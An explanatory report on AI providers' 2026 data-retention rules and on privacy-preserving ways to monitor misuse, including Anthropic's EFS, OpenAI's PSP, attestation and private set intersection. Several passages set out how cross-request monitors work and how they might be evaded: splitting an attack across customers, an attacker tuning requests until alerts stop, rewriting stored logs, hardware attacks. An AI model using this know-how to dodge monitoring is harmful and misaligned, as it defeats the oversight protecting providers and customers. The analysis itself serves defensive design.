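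A business could still use older Claude models under ZDR. To use Fable 5, it had to switch on retention in a workspace, a part of its account with its own settings, while its other workspaces kept ZDR. On Microsoft's Foundry, the setting covered a whole Azure subscription, so the business needed a second subscription to keep ZDR for its other work. A law firm could therefore run Fable 5 on its marketing copy and an older model on its clients' files, but it probably wanted the better model most for those files.

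In June, Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if its systems flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that blocked copying and downloading. A log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys. Anthropic automatically deleted conversations after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required keeping them.

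By July, Anthropic had loosened this wording. The trigger for review was now "potential harm", and Anthropic could keep a conversation past 30 days if its automated systems flagged it. Its general terms already let it keep flagged API content for two years, so the new wording may only have brought the page into line with them. But in November, its list of Covered Models still gave the narrower exception, for safety investigations.

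Anthropic published a white paper with the rule. It covered the threats to the stored data, the privacy controls and, according to Forrester, the cases in which Anthropic would keep data longer. By October, Anthropic had removed the link to the paper from the help page.

### Where the logs were kept

Customers who bought Claude through Amazon or Google got conflicting answers about who would hold their text. According to a Hacker News post that quotes its launch announcement, AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS’s data and security boundary" once they opted in. At about the same time, Anthropic told them the data would stay in their AWS environment.

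| Date and source | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, AWS | Leaves AWS's boundary | No statement |
| About June 10, Anthropic | Stays in "your AWS environment" | Stays in "your GCP environment" |
| July and October, Anthropic | Stays in AWS | Stays in GCP |
| November, the cloud companies | Stays with AWS, which doesn't share it with model makers | Customers must share it with Anthropic |
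| December 4, Anthropic | AWS is the data processor | Stays within Google's environment |

AWS and Anthropic may have changed the arrangement within days of the launch, or one of the June descriptions may have been wrong. The change in wording also matters, because "your AWS environment" could mean storage that the customer controls, while "AWS" could mean Amazon's own. There was less doubt about Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS (a service that Anthropic runs itself and sells through Amazon), where Anthropic is the data processor.

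If Bedrock's logs stay with Amazon, neither Amazon nor Anthropic can compare them with logs from Anthropic's own API, so neither can see all of an operation that uses both services.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that several kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. In June it gave best-of-N jailbreaking, espionage by governments, and data extortion as examples. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the theft of a business customer's credentials, which is hard to notice without a record of how that customer normally behaves.

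Some of these examples support storing text better than others. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic already kept the results of its safety classifiers. If one key sent 300 variations of a forbidden prompt and the classifiers caught most of them, Anthropic would have many flags without storing the prompts. It would need the text mainly to find variations the classifiers had missed.

The case for keeping text is stronger when every step looks ordinary. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor cannot connect those sessions if it discards each request after checking it.

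Customers have their own reason to want logs when their credentials are stolen, because the thief may be attacking them. If the thief keeps traffic low, the logged text may be the only sign that something has changed.

Anthropic also expected the logs to reduce false alarms. Fable 5's safeguards could divert requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, and some of the diverted requests were harmless. Anthropic said diversions happened in under 5 percent of sessions. It promised to use the stored data only for safety and not to train new models on it.

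### Objections and refusals

Microsoft objected almost at once. On June 10, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was restricting employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that a rival might see flagged customer data or company details during an investigation. Microsoft keeps its own Azure customers' prompts for up to 30 days by default, so it seems to have objected to Anthropic having access rather than to storage itself.

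The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports this and says many businesses also declined to use the model, but doesn't name or count them. June usage wouldn't have shown how many declined either, because Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on June 12, in a statement that pointed to the US government, and didn't restore Fable 5 until July 1. The 30-day rule still applied when the model returned, as Lutkus (2026) warned in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

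Customers objected partly because Anthropic staff might read flagged conversations. They told Anthropic that they work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Even if an Anthropic reviewer judged a lawyer's prompt harmless, the client might never have agreed to let that reviewer see it. Storing logs with Anthropic could also add a new holder of sensitive data, which may require a company to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Anthropic already kept some logs under its HIPAA agreements, so health law did not rule out storage entirely, but a hospital's promises to its partners could still prevent it from agreeing.

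*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that stored text can also leak or end up in court. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said this did not affect its ZDR customers, whose data it had never stored. Deleting logs after 30 days gives much weaker protection, since Anthropic makes an exception for legal duties and a court could order it to keep the logs before they are deleted.

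Other critics disliked how much Anthropic left to its own judgement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published its specific criteria for deciding what is unsafe. At launch Anthropic promised to delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases". It had named the exceptions, though the July wording made them broader. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* overstated the problem by reading the promise as permission to keep data for as long as Anthropic liked. The same commenter pointed out that a coding agent's traffic can amount to a company's entire codebase. For a software firm, 30 days of logs could contain most of what it sells.

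Customers also had to accept the rule or go without the model, whatever their contracts said about retention. Some might not even get that choice. Forrester pointed out that any software supplier could switch to Fable 5 overnight, so a bank that had turned the model down might still have its data logged through a supplier's product. Forrester advised clients to put retention terms into their supplier contracts.

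Forrester also saw a possible link to government access, because the 30-day window matched one in a White House executive order. But Forrester describes that order as setting up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, which is no reason to think that officials would see customers' prompts.

### Did the logs catch anything?

In a passage of its August 14 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for stopping attacks that span several requests. The following week, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would find such attacks while preserving ZDR. Anthropic's willingness to lose business suggests that it believed its own argument, but whether the argument was right depends on what attacks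 the logs helped it catch.

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's statement in the same risk report that it caught several attacks using hijacked accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks there were, how far back its systems had to look, or whether metadata would have been enough. The 2025 espionage and extortion campaigns that it cites on its help page support the claim that a history of requests is useful, but Anthropic found them before it overrode anyone's ZDR agreement.

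Anthropic most needed to show that serious misuse was going undetected in ZDR traffic, which is hard to show because nobody kept the traffic. One good hint is that the scientists on the virus-research platform Anthropic banned in May kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR.

Logs also let a company check for harm after its live checks have failed, as another incident in the risk report, summarised by ai.rud.is, shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting for the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models switched off both the blocking biological classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could run a newer classifier over them afterwards. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic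 found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. But a 30-day log would have covered only the last of those eleven months.

Published cases offer some support for keeping logs for 30 days. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month, so a one-week log would have missed much of both campaigns. Anthropic could test the choice by running its monitors over windows of one, seven and 30 days and counting the attacks they detect in each window, including only attacks in which every request passed the live checks. It could publish those counts and the number of false alarms without naming any customers. Brown and colleagues' experiments with planted attacks make it plausible that the monitors would detect more attacks over longer windows.

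### The September change

On August 20, Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the 30 days of logs in their own cloud accounts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* adds that Anthropic had spent months developing the option with customers in regulated industries. On September 1, Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, automated systems scan the logs, which the customer can store, and send any warnings to the customer's own staff.

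Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers and had talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important. One firm quoted in the announcement said the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously couldn't. These customers had bargaining power that others lacked. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The June rule stayed in place for non-enterprise subscribers.

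EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. The offer excluded the Mythos models and covered only a customer's "own internal business applications". A bank could use it for staff tools, but Quillmark couldn't normally use it for a writing assistant sold to the public. Some products built on Claude could offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Live classifiers and the usage policy still applied to all traffic, and Anthropic could withdraw ZDR, for instance after misuse.

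The temporary option is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic may have reasoned that known companies using the model internally were unlikely to have a coordinated group of abusers among their users. That would explain the limit on products sold to the public, but thieves can steal internal keys too, a danger Anthropic had stressed that same day. It seems to have decided to accept the risk for a few months.

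*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. In early December the 30-day rule was still the default for every Covered Model, though temporary ZDR and EFS were available to customers whom Anthropic or their cloud provider accepted. Anthropic now calls the old arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had objected in August that a log is still compulsory when it is kept in the customer's own cloud. A customer that wants no copy to exist anywhere can get that from Legacy ZDR but not from EFS ZDR.

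## Can a provider scan logs that stay under the customer's control?

A provider can scan a single customer's logs while they stay under that customer's control, and by December 2026 both Anthropic (with EFS) and OpenAI (with Private Safety Processing, or PSP) had systems for doing it. In both, the customer can keep the record of its own prompts and outputs, the provider's software searches that record for patterns, and the provider's staff don't see the text. It is much less certain that either system can connect one customer's record with another's. If neither can, the invoice gang would probably go undetected by both.

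### A prompt's path under EFS

Suppose Northmere, a fictional insurer, lets its engineers use Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API with every EFS option switched on. An engineer asks Claude for a script that lists a database's tables.

1. Claude writes the script, and Anthropic's live classifiers check the exchange, as they do under the older ZDR agreements.
2. The prompt and the script go to Northmere's own cloud storage, encrypted with Northmere's key. Anthropic's name for these records is "Sealed Safety Data". After the transfer, as Pogorelec reports, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
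3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of Northmere's traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a login or key.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it writes a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. Northmere's security staff can collect the report from their storage or through an API, and feed it into the software they already use for other security alerts.

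Northmere's staff then decide what to do. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but Northmere pays its cloud company for storing, reading and writing the logs. Anthropic warned customers about egress fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves an account. This suggests that in some setups the software scans the text outside the customer's account.

Northmere also gives up some features. Under EFS, the batch service doesn't accept new jobs and Anthropic's hosted agents don't run, according to Anthropic's API documentation. A customer that uses its own encryption key also can't get structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) from Covered Models.

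Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A customer could keep its logs in its own account and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations, so you can't tell who can read a customer's text just from its use of EFS. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment.

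Anthropic still makes its two-year exception for flagged text under every arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with its other terms. The exception may apply only to text that the live classifiers flag before the transfer, or the wording may be out of date. A customer that needs certainty should settle the point in its contract.

### The two forms of PSP

OpenAI previewed PSP in August 2026, and its documentation now lists two versions. The first, ZDR with PSP, resembles EFS. The customer sets up storage that it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't get the text even after an alert.

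The second version, Private Retention with PSP (formerly Eyes Off), is not zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI can notify a ZDR customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for ZDR. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and staff may not read them unless the law requires it. Private Retention covers three of OpenAI's API services, compared with 13 for ZDR.

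In August, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to any content it stored under PSP. Its documentation describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted without specifying who holds the keys, and refers readers to a technical white paper. Customers can lock OpenAI out of the logs if they hold the keys, but must rely on OpenAI's internal rules if OpenAI holds them.

Private Retention may also record too little to expose an attack split across several requests. For at least two services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. If the sample were one request in ten and a gang sent five unflagged requests, the log would contain two or more of them only about 8 percent of the time.

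| | EFS, all options on | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's cloud storage | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer controls the storage | Customer, under the August plan; documentation names no holder |
| What reads the text | Anthropic's software, or the cloud company's | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
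| What the provider's staff receive | Not stated in the announcement | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who receives the full alert | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who can act on it | Customer; Anthropic's usage policy still applies | Customer and OpenAI | Customer and OpenAI |
| When staff may read content | If the customer shares it; the rule on flagged content is unclear | If the customer shares it; suspected child abuse images | The same, and where the law requires it |
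| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta; Microsoft Foundry to follow | Listed in the documentation; needs approval and setup | Listed in the documentation; OpenAI decides who moves to it |

OpenAI had planned to begin the rollout in September but doesn't say in its documentation how many customers use PSP. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Pogorelec reports that customers in the EFS beta could store their logs with Amazon or Google. Anthropic had also promised support for Microsoft's storage in September.

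### Staff can't see it, but software can read it

A guarantee that staff can't see the text is weaker than a guarantee that software can't read it, and neither PSP nor EFS could offer the stronger one. A monitor needs Northmere's prompts unencrypted at some point, because it has to read them to detect that four of them together amount to a theft.

Customer-held keys still give Northmere some control over access to its records. In a typical setup, the monitor needs Northmere's key service to unlock each batch of records. The service logs each request, and Northmere can refuse it, though the provider would probably then stop serving Northmere its most capable models. The log would show that the monitor opened a batch, but not what it did with the records. For example, a bug might copy a paragraph into an error report that engineers read.

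The monitor also needs some memory to detect behaviour over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It could reread the whole log each time, or it could keep risk scores, embeddings or summaries from earlier readings. Some of these derived signals reveal a lot about the original text, so a customer should ask where the monitor stores them as well as where the prompts are kept.

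### Locking the software in a box

Hardware can limit what the software does with the text. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that its operator can't look into. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that this holds even if the provider has full administrative control of the server. It gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as examples of clouds built to keep users' data from the provider.

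The customer also needs to know which program is inside the protected area. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. When the program loads, the chip computes a hash of it.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer.
3. Northmere's key service checks the signature, then compares the hash with the one for the program that Northmere approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the key service sends the decryption key into the protected area.

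Changing one line of the program changes its hash, so a version that secretly copied prompts to OpenAI would not receive the key. The narrow alert format also limits leaks. An alert with ten possible categories and three severity levels can carry fewer than five bits of information, so even a program designed to leak data would need thousands of alerts to send out a page of text.

Attestation identifies the program but can't prove that the program is safe or accurate. Somebody has to read the code to confirm that the approved version sends out only the alert. Publishing the code would let attackers study it, so an auditor who agrees to keep it secret may have to do the review.

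Attackers can also break the hardware's protections. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secrets from areas protected by Intel and AMD hardware, including some of the keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud provider has.

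A monitor that is a language model usually runs on specialised AI chips, so the protection must cover those too. Anthropic considered two ways to do this in a white paper on confidential inference, which means running a model on data the operator can't see. The AI chip can have its own protection, or a protected area on an ordinary processor can act as a bridge to the chip.

Anthropic wrote that paper before it announced EFS. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, describes OpenAI's research on the same methods for safety checks. But neither company mentioned trusted execution environments or attestation when it announced its system. Their research shows that they understand these methods, but a customer would need a specific statement that PSP or EFS uses them before relying on them.

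### Do the systems compare one customer with another?

Anthropic argues it needs stored data that can be "correlated across time and accounts". OpenAI describes PSP as finding patterns "across related interactions" and names coordination across accounts as a risk. Neither company said in its announcement whether the accounts could belong to different customers. An "account" might be one engineer's login, a project's API key or a whole company's contract.

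The designs make a search within one customer's logs seem more likely than one across customers. Each customer has its own storage, and under EFS it can have its own keys and receive its own alerts. On Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't run the monitor. Agreements that restrict combining customers' personal data still apply. If a match depended on a competitor's prompts, the provider would have to send Northmere an alert that left out half the evidence.

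A wider search is still technically possible. The monitor could open two customers' logs and compare them in a protected area that releases only the matches. It could keep an index of rare names from every customer, or use cryptographic methods that compare signals without revealing them. The provider would need permission to pool data in any of these ways, and EFS customers would probably expect it to tell them.

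OpenAI could instead compare the alerts it already receives, but they contain too little information to reveal coordination. If 2,000 customers each produced one alert a week, spread evenly over ten categories and three severities, each combination of category and severity would appear at about 67 unrelated customers every week. The invoice gang's polite reminders also might not trigger an alert at either Quillmark or Deskhand.

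A monitor that scans only one customer's logs is more likely to detect an attack run entirely through that customer's accounts than one spread across several customers. In the earlier example, the attack sent 100 slightly suspicious requests from 25 accounts. If one customer owns all 25 accounts and the monitor can tell which requests belong together, the formula for weak evidence gives the full strength of 3.0. If the accounts are spread evenly over five customers, each customer's monitor has only 20 of the requests, and the strength falls to about 1.3. With the alarm set at 3.0, each monitor then has about a 5 percent chance of detecting the attack.

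Moving logs to customers could make cross-customer detection harder than it was under the 30-day rule. Under that rule, Anthropic itself held the text of many direct customers, so searching across them was technically simple, whether or not the contracts allowed it. Each customer that moves its logs into its own storage removes its text from that collection.

Quillmark might not qualify for EFS. Anthropic offers it to eligible organisations and said in September that it was working to support outside products that serve them. A writing assistant open to anyone with an email address might have to stay on ordinary logs, where the provider could still search its text.

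### One alert, from detection to appeal

Suppose Northmere also uses an OpenAI model, under ZDR with PSP. Over nine days, someone using one engineer's key asks the model how to list the tables in a customer database, which columns usually contain bank details, how to compress very large files, and what kinds of outgoing traffic are detected by security tools. The live checks let every request through.

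On the tenth day, PSP connects the requests and raises an alert. OpenAI's staff receive something like "credential theft, high severity". Northmere receives the full alert, looks up the requests in its own logs and disables the key within minutes. It can do this quickly only if it stored an ID with each call. Meanwhile, OpenAI has to decide whether to restrict Northmere's access, although none of its staff has seen the evidence.

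Northmere then discovers that the engineer had lent the key to a security firm that Northmere had hired to test its defences. If OpenAI has already restricted the account, Northmere can appeal and choose what evidence to send. The contract with the security firm would support its explanation without exposing any prompts. The prompts would be stronger evidence, but they describe real weaknesses in an insurer's database.

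OpenAI can't easily check what Northmere sends. A criminal company could produce a similar contract, submit 40 innocent prompts and leave out three harmful ones. The provider could keep a hash of every request, computed with a random number so that nobody could work out a short prompt by guessing. During an appeal, it could hash the submitted records and compare them with the stored hashes to see whether the customer had changed or left out any. Neither company described such a check when it announced its system. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of private safety systems.

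If Northmere refuses to share anything, OpenAI has only the alert, the account's history and Northmere's explanation. It could restore access and watch for a second alert, or keep the restriction and risk punishing an honest company. The right choice probably depends on the type of misuse suspected. A provider might accept an insurer's explanation that it was testing a database, but demand more evidence before restoring access after an alert about biological weapons.

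Under EFS, the Safety Case would go to Northmere, and Anthropic promises that its own employees don't have to review it. In its September announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether it also receives a copy, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious Safety Case. Gogia described OpenAI's approach as leaving the case with the customer and the alert with the provider. EFS may leave both with the customer.

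### Who deals with the false alarms?

Neither company gave a false-alarm rate when it announced its system. Suppose Northmere has 10,000 employees, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each month. Northmere's staff would investigate 120 false alerts a year. If thieves stole one key in that time, more than 99 percent of the alerts would be false even if the monitor caught the theft.

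Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A big insurer can handle ten extra alerts a month, and its staff can recognise a hired security tester much faster than Anthropic's could. But a company with two IT workers may start ignoring the alerts.

The provider also finds it harder to learn from the monitor's mistakes. When Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations, they could notice that the same harmless database tool had triggered alarms at 50 companies, then correct the monitor. Under EFS, each company might privately dismiss the same false alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help confirm real misuse and clear false positives. It also promises not to use EFS data to train classifiers, so it may depend on customers to report which alerts were wrong,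 and those customers could be mistaken or lying.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. The software company whose AI key the ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks would have wanted an alert on the first day. Alerts would also work for a company whose AI agent had started breaking into systems nobody had asked it to access, which is another use Anthropic intends for EFS.

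Scanning logs that stay under the customer's control works badly if the customer is a company set up by a gang, because the gang would receive an alert each time the monitor detected its work. It could keep changing how it divided the task until the alerts stopped. Keeping the detector's details secret gives less protection when attackers can run experiments like this. The provider could delay alerts or make them vague, but that would also hurt honest customers who need to shut off a thief's access.

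PSP offers more protection here because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can act on its own. Under either system, the live classifiers still check each request, and the provider can screen companies before accepting them. Screening may fail with resellers. If the ZDR partners that kept serving the banned virus researchers had used EFS, the warnings would have gone to those partners, who presumably earned money from the traffic.

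A customer that controls the storage might also delete or rewrite records before the monitor reads them. The word "sealed" in Anthropic's name for the records may refer to protection against this. Large cloud companies sell write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing a file for a set period, and a provider could require customers to use it.

Honest companies have a similar weakness if a thief takes over an administrator's login. The thief could read the alerts, learn that the monitor had detected the theft and switch off the messages to the security team. The logs would be worth stealing too, because they could contain a month of the company's code, plans and legal questions. Keeping the logs and alerts in a separate cloud account, with different administrators, would reduce both risks. It would also stop an employee who misuses the model from opening the alert about it.

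### Who can check the promises?

In August, The Next Web noted that the technical detail behind PSP wasn't yet public. OpenAI's documentation now cites a white paper, but that is still the company's own account of its system. Gogia thinks such systems are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them. The big banks that helped Anthropic design EFS have strong security teams, which makes an obvious flaw less likely. But they also wanted the most capable models, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

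An auditor could ask the provider's engineers to try to open a customer's logs and see whether the controls stop them. The auditor could also plant made-up attacks in a customer's traffic, count the alerts, and check that none contained any of the text. The auditor would have to repeat the audit, because providers change their detectors as attackers adapt, and each new version has a new hash. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges for this kind of system.

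With the provider's permission, two customers could also test whether a monitor compares their records. They would write a harmless imitation of an attack and divide it so that neither half looked suspicious. Each would run its half alone, and if no alert appeared, they would run both halves in the same week. If an alert appeared only when both halves ran, and the same thing happened when they repeated the test, that would be good evidence that the monitor had connected the two companies. The lack of an alert would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the provider might have found the match but decided it wasn't allowed to tell either customer.

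## Can customers' signals be compared or counted without revealing them?

Quillmark and Deskhand could check whether they share a fraudster by swapping their user lists, but each list names thousands of honest people and the two companies may be competitors. Cryptographers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1980s. Some methods reveal only the items that two lists have in common, and others reveal only how many companies have seen the same item.

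### Why hashing isn't enough

Two companies could compare their users' email addresses by hashing them, as OpenAI and Anthropic advise for end-user labels, but the hashes wouldn't fully hide the addresses. Although a good hash function can't be reversed, anyone with the list of hashes can guess an address, hash it and check whether the result is on the list.

There are few enough phone numbers to guess them all. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues narrowed the world's possible mobile numbers to about 118 billion and hashed every one in under 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. With a table prepared in advance, they could reverse a hash in 0.14 milliseconds on average.

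A guesser who has a list of real email addresses can match hashes to those addresses without trying every possible one. In a 2024 blog post, staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warn companies not to treat hashed identifiers as anonymous. They describe a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

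Quillmark and Deskhand could mix a secret key into every hash to stop outsiders from testing guesses. But their hashes would match only if they used the same key, and with that key each could test guesses against the other's list. If they gave the job to a third company, that company would see both lists.

### Comparing lists with two secret keys

In private set intersection, each company has its own secret key, and two entries can match only after both companies have applied their keys. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, describe a version that Google has used for years to measure advertising. Applied to the two software companies, the basic method works like this:

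1. Quillmark uses a public hash function to turn each email address into a number, h. It raises h to a secret power a and sends the result, hᵃ, to Deskhand.
2. Deskhand raises each number it receives to its own secret power b and sends back hᵃᵇ. It also sends its own users' addresses in the form hᵇ.
3. Quillmark raises Deskhand's numbers to the power a, which gives hᵇᵃ.
4. Quillmark compares the two sets of results. An address on both lists gives the same number in both, because hᵃᵇ equals hᵇᵃ.

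The companies do this arithmetic in a system where nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret powers. A toy version keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose an address hashes to 4, Quillmark's secret power is 3 and Deskhand's is 5. Quillmark computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and Deskhand then computes 18⁵, which leaves 3. In the other order, Deskhand computes 4⁵, which leaves 12, and Quillmark computes 12³, which also leaves 3. A different address that hashes to 9 would end up as 6.

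Deskhand can't test guesses against the numbers it receives because it doesn't know a. If Deskhand returns the numbers in their original order, Quillmark can see which of its users are on both lists, but if Deskhand shuffles them, Quillmark learns only how many are. Google's version shuffles them because an advertiser needs to know only how many people saw an advert and then bought something, and how much they spent in total. A fraud investigator would normally need the version that keeps the order.

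These comparisons cost little. Google typically ran about 1,000 a day between each pair of companies, with around 100,000 items on each side. Ion and colleagues estimated that one comparison took 74 seconds of computing and cost 0.084 cents, three quarters of it for sending data. At that price, comparing every pair among 2,000 API customers would take about two million comparisons and cost around $1,700.

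The method is weaker against a company that lies about its list. Google's version assumes that both sides follow the steps, and even if they do, it can't verify that the entries are real. Quillmark could add a million guessed addresses and learn which of them belong to Deskhand's users. Hagen and colleagues point out that private set intersection can't prevent this kind of guessing in messaging apps, and propose strict limits on how many new contacts a user can check. Companies could similarly cap the size of their lists and let an auditor check where the entries came from.

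Google's system can also be set to stop if the overlap is too small, which makes it harder to learn about one person from a total. With that setting on, the system would be no use for finding a gang member with one account at each company, because the overlap would be exactly one.

Hundreds of honest bookkeepers may use both products, so comparing all users would mostly turn up innocent people. The companies would do better to compare only accounts they had already banned or suspected. Two AI providers could do the same with the payment cards and email addresses of banned accounts. Private set intersection seems best suited to that task, because neither provider holds the other's records and the items can be matched exactly.

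Each company could also help the invoice gang's victims by listing the rare supplier names that appear in its users' prompts. The made-up supplier would match if the gang spelled it the same way both times. Any real supplier that customers of both companies were chasing would also match, and each company would learn a little about the other's business.

### Reworded prompts

A good hash function gives unrelated results for two texts that differ by one letter, so exact matching fails when someone rewords a prompt. Comparing shingles (short, overlapping sequences of words or characters) instead of whole texts would catch only lightly edited prompts.

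Cryptographers have developed fuzzy private set intersection, which finds pairs of items across two lists that are close but not necessarily identical. If the items were embeddings, a company would choose a maximum distance, and the protocol would report a match whenever an embedding on one list was within that distance of one on the other.

Embeddings are difficult to compare privately because they are long lists of numbers. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares how much work existing protocols require. In many of them, part of the work doubles with every number added to the embedding. This multiplies that part by about 1,000 for an embedding of ten numbers, and by a figure with 155 digits for one of 512.

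Newer protocols avoid this growth in two steps. They first give items identifiers so that any two close items share one, then check the exact distance only between items whose identifiers match. Yang and colleagues' version ran 9 to 145 times as fast as two earlier protocols of this kind, and the resources it needs grow only in proportion to the length of the embeddings and of the lists.

To get this speed, they assume that every item on a list is clearly separated from all the others in at least one dimension. Quillmark's logs would violate this assumption because they contain thousands of almost identical payment reminders. Singh, Jia and Kate (2026), in *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for Real-World Datasets*, found that real data generally don't meet such assumptions, and they offer a way to convert existing protocols to work under a weaker assumption. Paik and Seo (2026), in *Fuzzy Private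 Set Intersection under Density-Bounded Assumptions*, allow items to be close together up to a fixed limit. But their protocol measures distance by the largest difference in any one dimension, whereas people usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between them.

In *Doubly Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for High-dimensional Data with Cosine Similarity*, Son, Paik and colleagues present a method that handles cosine similarity. They matched embeddings of 512 numbers in a few minutes, but the work grows with the product of the two list sizes, and two lists of 100,000 prompts make 10 billion pairs. The method also needs the items on one list to be well separated, so a company would probably have to keep only one example of each common request.

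A less resource-intensive option is to apply locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar items the same hash, and then run ordinary private set intersection. Yang and colleagues describe a design like this whose overhead grows only in proportion to the size of the lists, though it matches less accurately. The lower accuracy may be acceptable for a first search across many customers, because an investigator could check the matches afterwards.

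Companies also need to know what a match discloses. In Yang and colleagues' protocol, the receiving company gets the other side's matching item. If that item is an embedding, the receiver may be able to rebuild much of the prompt. Son and colleagues' protocol tells the receiver only which of its own items matched. Customers would find this much easier to accept.

### Adding up reports

A provider may want to know how many of its customers have seen the same indicator, without learning which ones. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, can produce this count using secret sharing. Each customer splits its answer into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers.

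Suppose three customers report whether they have seen a certain bank account number, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and all sums keep only the last three digits. Each customer splits its report into two pieces and sends one to each of two servers. Quillmark splits its 1 into 417 and 584, which add up to 1,001. Deskhand splits its 1 into 902 and 99. Northmere, which hasn't seen the number, splits its 0 into 250 and 750. The first server adds up the first pieces and gets 569, and the second server adds up the second pieces and gets 433. These two totals add up to 1,002, so the count is 2, and neither server has seen any customer's report.

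Without further checks, one customer could send pieces that add up to 500 and ruin the count. Prio makes each customer attach a proof that its hidden answer is 0 or 1, which the servers can check without seeing the answer. The answers stay private only if the two servers don't share their pieces. A provider that ran both could read every answer, so another organisation would have to run at least one.

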